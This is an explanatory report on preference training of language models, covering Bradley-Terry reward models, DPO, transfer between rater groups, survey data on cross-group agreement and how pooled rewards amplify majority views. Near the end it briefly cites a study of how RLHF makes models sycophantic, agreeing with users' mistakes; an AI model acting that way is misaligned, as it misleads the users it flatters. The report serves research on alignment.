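# Training AI on one group's preferences: when they carry over to other groups and when they displace them

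## How preference training works, and what can happen to a second group

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers push it toward the answers people prefer. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a passage but can't reliably answer a question. Post-training comes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preferences shape the qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tone, length, how much to caution, and what counts as good advice.

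The people who supply those preferences are often not the people who will use the model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply them for InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose method later developers built on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the resulting model matched the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. More than 96% of their data was in English. Lambert still lists as an open question whether preferences that paid workers express on the job carry over to the users of the finished model.

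A group here is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as country, language, political party or gender. Members of a group disagree with each other, so "the group's preference" usually means the majority's. In this section, group A is the people who supply the training judgements, and group B is some other set of users. Training on A's judgements may make the model serve B better, make no difference to B, or make the model follow A's norms instead of B's.

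### From one click to a changed model

In an invented example, a user writes that her father expects her to take over the family shop but she would rather move abroad, and asks what she should do. The model produces two responses. One tells her to follow her own plans and break the news kindly. The other suggests working out an arrangement with the family that keeps the shop going. A rater from group A chooses the first. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

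A rater's click records little information. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the mark to a binary label before training. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason, which may have been that the first response put the daughter's wishes ahead of the family's, or just that it was shorter and clearer. Collecting many comparisons makes up for some of this. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

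Developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. The usual link between scores and clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training minimises −log σ(r of the chosen response − r of the rejected one), which is large whenever the rejected response has the higher score. If 73% of A's raters pick "follow your own plans", a well-fitted reward model scores that response about one point higher than the alternative.

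The next step changes the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process wanders into strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the form of the best solution to this trade-off, with π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference model's:

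π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

For any two responses, then, training multiplies the odds between them by exp((r₁ − r₂) / β). Suppose that of the two answers about the shop, the reference model gives "follow your own plans" 20% of the time and the family arrangement 80%. With a one-point lead and β = 1, the 20% rises to about 40%. With β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%. A's raters themselves split 73 to 27, so a weak penalty can turn a clear majority into near-unanimity. (Where the excess favours one group beyond its share of the data, the term is amplification.)

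Rafailov and colleagues then ran the formula backwards. If the best model follows from the scores, the scores must follow from the model: r(y) equals β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss for training the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

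loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that the rater prefers the chosen response is one half. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model's implied scores rank in the wrong order.

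This report also refers to two other methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training and teaches the model to imitate example answers, without using rejected answers to show it what to avoid. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the others. *Range-GRPO* (2026) defines the amount of reinforcement as the answer's reward minus the samples' average reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. The "group" in GRPO's name means these sampled answers, not people.

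None of these formulas includes a variable for who is asking, so the model's probabilities depend only on the prompt. If a woman from group B types the question about the shop in the same words, and nothing in the text marks her as different, she gets the same odds that group A's raters set. The updates also change parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so group A's choices affect answers to questions that no rater saw.

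### Three ways B can meet A's data

In the simplest arrangement, developers train on A's preferences and B uses the model unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement of how well preferences carry over in this way. They split their contractors into five sets, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out set with 69.6%. Chance accuracy is 50%, and two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models kept most of the achievable improvement over chance. But the contractors all came from one pool, had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the drop between countries could be much larger than these three points. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts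 where people disagree about the right behaviour.

Pooling instead puts A's and B's judgements into one training run. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this in a controlled experiment, using questions for which it has the majority answers of two groups divided by party, education or religion. It keeps the prompts and the number of examples (2,500 for party, 1,950 for education, 1,300 for religion) fixed across eleven mixtures and varies only p, the share of the signal that comes from one group. In SFT, the model imitates that group's majority answer in a proportion p of the examples. In DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, and p sets how often that group's answer is labelled "chosen". In GRPO, the group whose answer earns the reward is selected again each time a prompt comes up, so it can change from one pass to the next.

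The remaining arrangement is to train on A's data first and B's afterwards. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many successive rounds of training, so this sequence is common, even if unintended. Here the risk is to A, whose preferences the later round may erase (forgetting). If developers use the A-trained model as the reference for B's round, the penalty on drift penalizes every move away from A's answers, including the moves B's data call for.

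### Four outcomes

*Positive transfer* means that training on A's data makes the model match B's preferences better, and *interference* means that it makes the match worse. *No effect* means, in practice, that any change is too small to tell from sampling noise.

Preference training leaves a model's stances unchanged more often than the formulas might suggest. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and tracked their stances on topics such as abortion and immigration. The stances mostly stayed close to where SFT had left them. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets tend to differ in wordiness or tone but take much the same position, so training on them does little to change a stance. When the team wrote pairs with opposed stances for 9,453 prompts, DPO did change the models' stances.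 If A's raters had compared a crisp and a rambling version of "follow your own plans", their choices would have done little to change the model's advice to B about the shop.

Interference occurs even between datasets with the same stated purpose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on labels from weaker models and tests them on preference data from other sources. In one case, a method that kept only confident labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, scored very well on that dataset but showed negative transfer to Anthropic's harmlessness data. This shows that a gain on one dataset can come with a loss on another, but not that the same happens between groups of people.

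*Displacement* is narrower than interference. It means that the model gives A's answer to B's users on questions where the two groups differ. A model can also get worse for B without displacement. For example, training on A's short English prompts might make the model clumsy in B's language, giving B's users bad answers that nobody in A would want either. More training in B's language might fix the clumsiness, but it would not fix displacement, such as when a woman in B gets fluent advice that her family finds shameful.

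### A small transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows these outcomes as numbers, with one row for each training group and one column for each test group. Each cell gives the share of test pairs on which the trained model picks the same response as the test group's majority. The figures below are invented and use the same 1,000 test pairs for both groups. An extra row above the two-by-two matrix shows the starting model's results.

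| | Match with A's choices | Match with B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 54% |
| After training on A | 83% | 59% |
| After training on B | 68% | 74% |

Training on A's data raises accuracy for B from 54% to 59%, a gain of 5 points. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.6 points, so this looks like a real but modest positive transfer. Training on B's own data would have raised accuracy by 20 points, to 74%.

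B's score rose to 59% during training, but without the starting row, a reader could blame the training for the whole 24-point gap between B and A's 83%. Real starting models can lean much further towards one group than this invented one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses only survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and a second group take opposite sides, each with a majority of more than 65%. Before any training on either group, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the held-out political questions. Each question has two possible answers, so the model could have matched the second group on at most 18%. If training on the liberal group's answers then lowered that from 18% to 10%, it would account for eight points of the mismatch, and the rest would have been there before.

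The +5 also hides something. Suppose A and B make the same choice on 700 of the 1,000 pairs and opposite choices on the other 300, the disagreement pairs. Here is one way to arrive at the matrix's figures for B:

| | Starting model | After training on A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 pairs where A and B agree | 420 match B | 560 match B | +140 |
| 300 pairs where they disagree | 120 match B | 30 match B | −90 |
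| All 1,000 pairs | 540 match B | 590 match B | +50 |

The model improved for both groups on the shared pairs, but its match with B on the disagreement pairs fell from 40% to 10%. Each pair has only two responses, so every lost match means that A's answer replaced B's. The same training run produced both positive transfer and displacement, but the average showed only the positive transfer.

Whether preferences "generalize" or "overwrite" therefore depends on the prompt, and one training run can do both. Even whether B gains or loses on average depends on which prompts are in the test. In the example, B gains 20 percentage points on shared pairs (60% to 80%) and loses 30 on disagreement pairs, so the two cancel when shared pairs make up 60% of the test. The A-trained model looks good for B when that share is higher and harmful when it is lower. A test set full of requests for summaries and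 train times will tend to show a gain for B, while one full of questions about marriage, religion and duty to parents may well show a loss.

Real models also show mixed results of this kind. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after standard preference training. The training improved the models' abilities in several languages, but it also created disparities between English dialects and between the opinions of different countries.

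The choice of columns matters as much as the choice of prompts. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size and one yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do. A model that reverses the groups, with 20% yes for the first and 80% for the second, still produces 50% yes overall, so a matrix with a single column for "all users" would show a perfect match.

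## Which preferences groups share, and which ought to carry over

In the invented matrix above, training on A's data helped B on average when the two groups agreed on more than 60% of the test pairs. How often real groups agree depends heavily on which questions researchers ask and which answers they offer.

### How much people agree

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and then had them talk to 21 language models. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to the participant's profile.

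Nearly everyone in the survey wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful. These qualities averaged between 86 and 89 on a 100-point scale of importance, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Matching the user's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So people disagree about how much a model's values matter to them, as well as about the values themselves.

The ratings are harder to interpret because participants wrote their own prompts, and few asked the same thing. One exception was whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked in nearly identical words. Their preferences still differed, so different topics don't fully explain the disagreement, though fourteen people is a very small sample. Model rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7b placed seven places higher among participants in Africa,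 and Llama-7b placed seven lower among those in Asia. Some of that may be chance, since sampling 100 people was enough to reorder the top ten. Other researchers have since used these ratings to build country-level reward models.

Attributes other than country sometimes divide people more. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and the UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 55. But a rank reflects the length, tone and competence of a model's answers as well as its values, so an older user who rates a model lower may just find it too chatty.

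On values, the two largest sources of evidence seem to contradict each other. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, a worldwide survey on topics such as religion, family and politics. The paper pairs sets of respondents who differ in one attribute and match on the rest, then measures how far apart their answers are. Answers were usually further apart in pairs that differed in country than in pairs that differed in gender, age, education or income. The comparison uses Cliff's delta, the share of comparisons in which the country gap is larger minus the share in which it is smaller. Delta was 0.85 against gender and 0.65 against education, the attribute whose gaps came closest to those for country.

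Community Alignment, a project at Meta, found almost the reverse. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast, a gift idea for a niece or help talking to one's mother. Participants chose among four responses. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and the team picked the other three to express two opposing values and a balance between them. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values (economic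 and physical security) to self-expression values.

Preferences varied widely along both dimensions within every country, but their distributions looked much alike from one country to another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were about everyday matters. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions came from questions about God, abortion and national pride, which a request for productivity hacks doesn't raise. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the same two countries can agree on most pairs of responses for one set of prompts and disagree on many for another.

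The similarity between countries also depends on a choice in the analysis. The main results exclude every case in which a participant picked the default Llama answer, because that answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive and would have skewed the set of options. But Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with Italy, France and Brazil in between. The main comparison therefore leaves out most of the American choices, along with the one option on which the countries visibly differed. The gap could reflect values, or how well a short American-made answer reads in Hindi. Either way, it is too strong to say that countries barely differ.

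Attitudes to using language models for emotional support fall somewhere in the middle. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) modelled these attitudes and found that demographic attributes explained most of the variation, while country had a smaller but statistically significant effect after accounting for these attributes. Whether people held a religious belief mattered more than which religion it was. A developer who grouped these users by country would therefore miss much of the variation in their attitudes.

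### How a dataset can show more agreement than exists

All of this assumes that people can express their differences. They often can't in ordinary preference data, because the model writes the candidate responses and raters only choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. Suppose the model produces four secular answers. A religious rater can't ask for a religious one, so she picks the clearest of the four. A secular rater picks the same answer, and the dataset records that the two agree.

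The Bradley-Terry formula makes the loss of information exact. Let a response's score for a group be its general quality q plus the group's weight w on spirituality s. The difference between two responses is then

r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + w × (s₁ − s₂)

If w is −1 for group A and +1 for group B, 27% of A's raters and 73% of B's choose a spiritual response (s = 1) over an equally well-written secular one (s = 0). When both responses are secular, s₁ − s₂ is zero, so w has no effect, and 73% of each group choose a response that is clearer by one point. Every value of w fits these secular comparisons equally well, so collecting more of them can't reveal that the groups differ.

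Real models produce sets like this. Zhang and colleagues sampled open-ended answers to their everyday prompts from 21 leading models and had GPT-4o judge which values each answer expressed. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which covered only 41% of the preference scores in the human survey. On average, 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't reliably help. It varies the wording, but differently worded answers can still give the same advice.

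As a rough example, suppose groups A and B would disagree on 300 of 1,000 prompts if every set of responses included both a traditional and a secular answer. If only 15% of sets include a traditional answer, regardless of the prompt, only 45 of those disagreements can appear, and the groups seem to agree on about 95% of prompts instead of 70%. A transfer matrix built from these data would make A's labels look very suitable for B, because the test lacks most of the disagreement pairs that could show harm.

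Labelling can also hide disagreement. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Outright error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements. Yet most public datasets either have one rater per example or publish a single consensus label, so anyone who trains on them can't see the disagreement.

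The remedy in Community Alignment is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a response less likely to join a set that already contains a similar one. The team asked one model to write all four candidates at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The prompt named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. In the calculation above, 180 of the 300 disagreements could now appear.

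To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues made three datasets using prompts from PRISM. The first had candidate responses sampled independently from one Llama model, the second kept PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used the new method with one model. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the response closest to a target value, so any failure to learn the value had to come largely from the candidates. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and then DPO. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the trained model expressed the target value more than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

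| Target value | One model, independent samples | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The first row matters most for group B. When all the candidates came from one model, a rater who always chose the more traditional answer could not make the trained model more traditional, because the candidates were so alike. Drawing them from 21 models allowed only a small shift, to 56%. If B's norms are missing from the models' usual answers, hiring raters from B and collecting data in the ordinary way may do little to add them. The standard datasets that left stances almost unchanged in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments also lacked contrast between candidates.

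Even with the remedy, 40% of sets contained no traditional response. The remedy also failed in one case, when showing the small model ten examples of survival-oriented answers, without further training, pushed it slightly in the opposite direction. The same GPT-4o judge both chose the training labels and scored the results. This is a fair way to test whether a model can learn a consistent preference, but it doesn't establish that traditional people would like what the model then writes.

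Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the public Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers compare raters on identical questions, something PRISM rarely allows. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, though annotators needed some English to be hired. The instructions for generating the shared prompts ruled out politics, health and human rights. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the shared prompts, which are best suited to measuring disagreement, leave out several subjects on which one would expect people to disagree.

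### What the raters are there to do

Even a developer who knew exactly where A and B differ would still have to decide whose answer B's users should get. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on why the developer consults raters, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

Under the *extension* model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A good rater chooses as the designers would, and the designers lose nothing by overruling one who doesn't. InstructGPT worked largely this way. Its researchers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing contractors.

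Under the *evidence* model, raters know something that the developers don't, either about the world, such as whether a drug is toxic, or about a community, such as what its members find offensive. Expertise qualifies a rater to judge the first kind of fact, but for the second, developers need either a representative sample of the community or people who know it well.

In the *authority* model, raters have a say because of who they are, somewhat like jurors. Coyne doubts that a single contractor could have such authority. A random or representative group might have it if the developer also agrees to be bound by its decisions.

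The models have opposite implications for how to treat raters who disagree. A developer who wants copies of its own judgement can sensibly drop them, and agreement between experts on a fact is a good sign. But if the developer wants to learn what a community thinks, or to give it a vote, dropping people who disagree discards the views it set out to collect. For this reason, Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority flatly inconsistent. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, since a jury can deserve obedience both because it tends to get the facts right and because of how the court chose its members.

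Three prompts show what this means for using A's labels on B's users.

If a user asks "What is the most paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day?", a label from a pharmacist in A is also good for B under the evidence model, because the toxic dose doesn't depend on the user's nationality. Under the extension model, the label also carries over if it matches what the developer believes, but then B's users inherit the developer's mistakes. The authority model is little help here, because a vote by a representative sample of B can't make a dose safe. Coyne recommends treating questions of dosage as evidence about facts. How sternly the answer should warn the user is a separate question, and A's pharmacist has no special knowledge of what B's users would find patronising.

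Suppose a user asks, "How can I read my wife's messages without her knowing?" and A's raters prefer a refusal. A company that forbids help with secret surveillance can extend that refusal to B whatever B's users think. On the evidence model, A's labels are evidence that the answer would harm someone, and it could harm a wife in B too. But that evidence may be incomplete. Coyne notes that people in a given position often foresee harms that outsiders miss, so women in B might know of dangers that A's raters didn't consider. On the authority model, A's raters have no standing to decide for B, and if a majority in B thought a husband was entitled to look, the model would seem to imply that he should be allowed to. Limiting what any majority may decide would avoid this awkward result, but that limit would need a justification from outside the model.

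Suppose a user in B asks, "My manager has invited me to dinner. Should I bring wine?" A's labels are evidence about manners in A, but not in B, where wine might be expected or might offend, unless the raters happen to know B. A also has no authority over B's dinners. Only the extension model could justify using A's labels, and only for a company that wants to give the same answer everywhere. Most companies would presumably rather give whatever advice is polite where the user lives, which is a reason for them to use raters who know B.

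A single response can contain a fact, a risk and a point of manners, so Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own raters and rules. The results still have to be weighed against each other, and Coyne concedes that someone must choose a model for that decision too.

### One standard or several

The case for a common standard is strongest where an answer affects people other than the user. The wife in the second prompt has no say in her husband's settings, and she should not lose her protection because he belongs to a group that approves. A common standard also makes it easier to hold a developer accountable. Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, but she raises the objection that auditors and regulators have no fixed behaviour to examine if every user gets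 a differently behaving model. Coyne adds that a company which claims to have deferred to local raters can shift blame onto them while keeping most of the control.

Community Alignment's survey found that people within a country differ widely. If that is right, a "local standard" is the local majority's standard. The daughter who would rather move abroad than take over the family shop may live in B and still want the advice that A's raters chose. Giving her B's majority answer because of her country could serve her worse than A's answer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat group labels as a way to define and check whom a model serves, and warn against assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint.

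However, a common standard always reflects the preferences of particular people. Gârbacea argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. She draws on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, though she grants that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models. In practice, the few thousand people a developer happened to hire set the standard. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with PRISM's American participants by letting a sample of people pick the model they rated highest, giving that model to everyone, and measuring how well other groups liked it. When 100 white participants chose, the population's average rating tended to be higher than when 100 representative participants did, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most widely liked model won only 45% of the time when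 it appeared alongside three others.

This argument seems decisive for style. Nobody else suffers if one user gets short answers and another gets long ones, and a single compromise length suits neither. The argument is nearly as strong for manners, because any group would consider an etiquette answer bad if it ignored local custom.

Gârbacea answers the shared-standards objection by limiting what may vary between users. Style, tone and level of detail may vary freely, while facts, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that harms third parties stay the same for everyone. On value-laden and emotionally charged subjects, she would allow variation only with safeguards, such as telling users what the model has inferred about them and letting them change it. This scheme handles the paracetamol and wine cases, but it helps less with harms that only one culture recognises, because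 someone must first decide whether they count as harms. Gârbacea would leave such boundaries to open deliberation that people can contest. That amounts to the authority model again, and it still requires deciding who is entitled to take part.

The shop question falls in the middle category. It has no correct answer that evidence could reveal, and it affects the father as well as the daughter. A model could describe both options and ask her which matters more to her, which would at least avoid choosing for her based on her country. But raters also judge this kind of response, and whether they prefer a model that asks or one that advises may vary between A and B.

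## What one reward score does with two groups' preferences

In the earlier example, all the raters who compared answers about the family shop came from group A. Suppose instead that 60% of the comparisons come from A and 40% from B. Everyone in A picks "follow your own plans", everyone in B picks the family arrangement, and the developers don't record who belongs to which group. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score.

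### The fitted score matches the average choice

Let p be the share of comparisons that "follow your own plans" wins, and d its lead in score over the other answer. With plenty of comparisons, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

loss(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so training settles where σ(d) = p, which means d = ln(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.6 the lead is ln(1.5), or 0.405 points.

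Real groups are rarely unanimous. If a share w of the data comes from A, and an answer wins with probability p_A among A's raters and p_B among B's, its overall probability of winning is p = w × p_A + (1 − w) × p_B. With w = 0.6, if 90% of A and 15% of B choose "follow your own plans", then p = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6, and the lead is again 0.405. The lead is also 0.405 if the groups don't differ and every rater chooses that answer 60% of the time. All three populations produce the same score, but always giving the majority's answer would fail every user in B when each group is unanimous, and would suit everyone about equally well when the groups don't differ.

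Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as group membership or a rater's passing mood. A pooled reward model cannot distinguish an even split between two firm camps from general indifference, because neither gives one response a higher score. Gârbacea writes that it cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split, but that goes slightly too far, since unanimous raters produce a large lead and evenly split raters produce none.

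Averaging choices also discards information about how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the answer with the information loses 80% of its comparisons with the answer that omits it, and scores 1.39 points lower.

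More comparisons can't guarantee that a pooled ranking follows average benefit. Suppose half the users in one population gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Exactly half the users choose the answer in both populations, so any method that receives only choices must rank it the same way in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the pooled ranking does follow average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Disagreement between groups usually violates this condition, because groups disagree much more about some answers than others.

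### From a 60/40 split to 98/2

Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(0.405 / β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the answers start out equally likely, the odds at β = 1 are 1.5 to 1, and the majority's answer appears 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so the majority's answer appears about 98% of the time and Group B's about 2%, although Group B supplied 40% of the data. DPO on the same pooled pairs has the same optimum, because its loss fits β times the difference in log ratios to the same 0.405.

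Even with a 51/49 split, the trained model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with no penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer. These figures assume that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training reaches the optimum. Real training runs may stop well short of that optimum, so the actual amplification has to be measured.

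### How the majority's favourite can lose

With only two answers, the majority's choice always gets the higher score, but with three it may not. If "take over the shop" is added as a third answer, A's raters (60%) might rank the answers, from best to worst, as own plans, arrangement, take over, while B's raters (40%) might rank them as arrangement, take over, own plans. Each cell below gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

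| | Own plans | Arrangement | Take over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own plans | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Arrangement | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Take over | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

"Follow your own plans" beats each alternative by 60 to 40, and most raters put it first. The reward model nevertheless gives the arrangement the highest score. Three scores can't reproduce all three win rates, and setting the slope of the loss to zero requires only that the sums match:

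for each answer i, the sum over the other answers j of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = the sum of i's observed win rates

Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rates, so the answers with larger sums must have higher scores. In this example the fitted scores are about 0 for own plans, 0.31 for the arrangement and −1.24 for taking over. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer the arrangement to own plans, but only 40% do. If the three answers start out equally likely, the policy at β = 1 gives the arrangement 51% of the time, own plans 38% and taking over 11%. At β = 0.1 it gives the arrangement 95% of the time, and own plans, the first choice of 60% of the raters, about one time in twenty.

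The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled data ranks answers in the same way. The underlying identity is much older than language models, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Whether this is a bad outcome is debatable, since nobody ranked the arrangement last and many people would call it a fair compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that favours broad acceptability over a narrower majority, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. But the Borda count can also pick an answer that has neither majority support nor the highest average utility. In a counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one answer wins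 every two-way vote and has an average utility of 6, compared with 2.8 and 2 for the others. It still loses on the Borda count because the runner-up beats the third answer by 90 to 10.

The winner also depends on which answers the developers show raters. If they sample candidates at random and a share s of them say "take over the shop", the average win rate of own plans exceeds that of the arrangement by 0.1 − 0.5 × s. The arrangement therefore wins only if more than a fifth of the candidates recommend taking over, which nobody ranks first. Ordinary sampling may well produce a smaller share, since the leading models in Community Alignment's tests seldom gave a traditional answer. Halpern and colleagues raise a related problem with near-duplicates, since a model that paraphrases one answer many times gives it extra weight in the average win rate of every other answer.

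The result also depends on how developers process the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the shop example, own plans would then win both of its comparisons and come first, as under the Copeland rule, which ranks options by their number of majority victories. Majority voting also erases the margin by turning a 60/40 pair into 100/0. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and only early stopping or a penalty on large scores limits that gap.

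Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone in A falsely ranked the arrangement last, its sum would drop from 1.4 to 0.8, and A's favourite would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have this incentive, although a paid worker who never sees the resulting model has little reason to act on it.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a free choice of score for every answer. Halpern and colleagues relax the second assumption by weighting the average by how often each answer appears among the candidates. Real reward models violate the other two, because they are trained on a few pairs per prompt and use one network to score every answer. The result therefore describes the target of training, and a particular reward model may rank a given set of answers differently.

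### Preference collapse

The 60% and 98% above are for a model that started out undecided. The next table shows how the results change with how often the starting model gave the majority's answer, using the same two answers and 60/40 split of raters.

| Starting share of the majority's answer | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
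| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

At β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only when the reference model was undecided. In the top row, the view of 60% of raters almost disappears, because the reference model rarely expressed it and the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer a probability of practically 0 or 1 and the trained model does too, so the preferences of people on the other side have practically no effect. The penalty causes this, so it can happen even with a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the bias.

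*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses why preference training can make models agree with users' mistakes, reaches a matching result. The shift from a given reward gap scales with q × (1 − q), where q is the starting share. In the table, a 0.405 lead at β = 1 moves a model that starts at 50% by 10 points, but one that starts at 99% by only 0.3 points.

To see whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model gave one response nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so at an average of one half per token, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. This weakens the evidence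 for collapse between viewpoints, because strong odds between two particular texts are weak evidence of how often the model takes each side. A long and a short response may both tell the daughter to leave, and thousands of different wordings may express each position.

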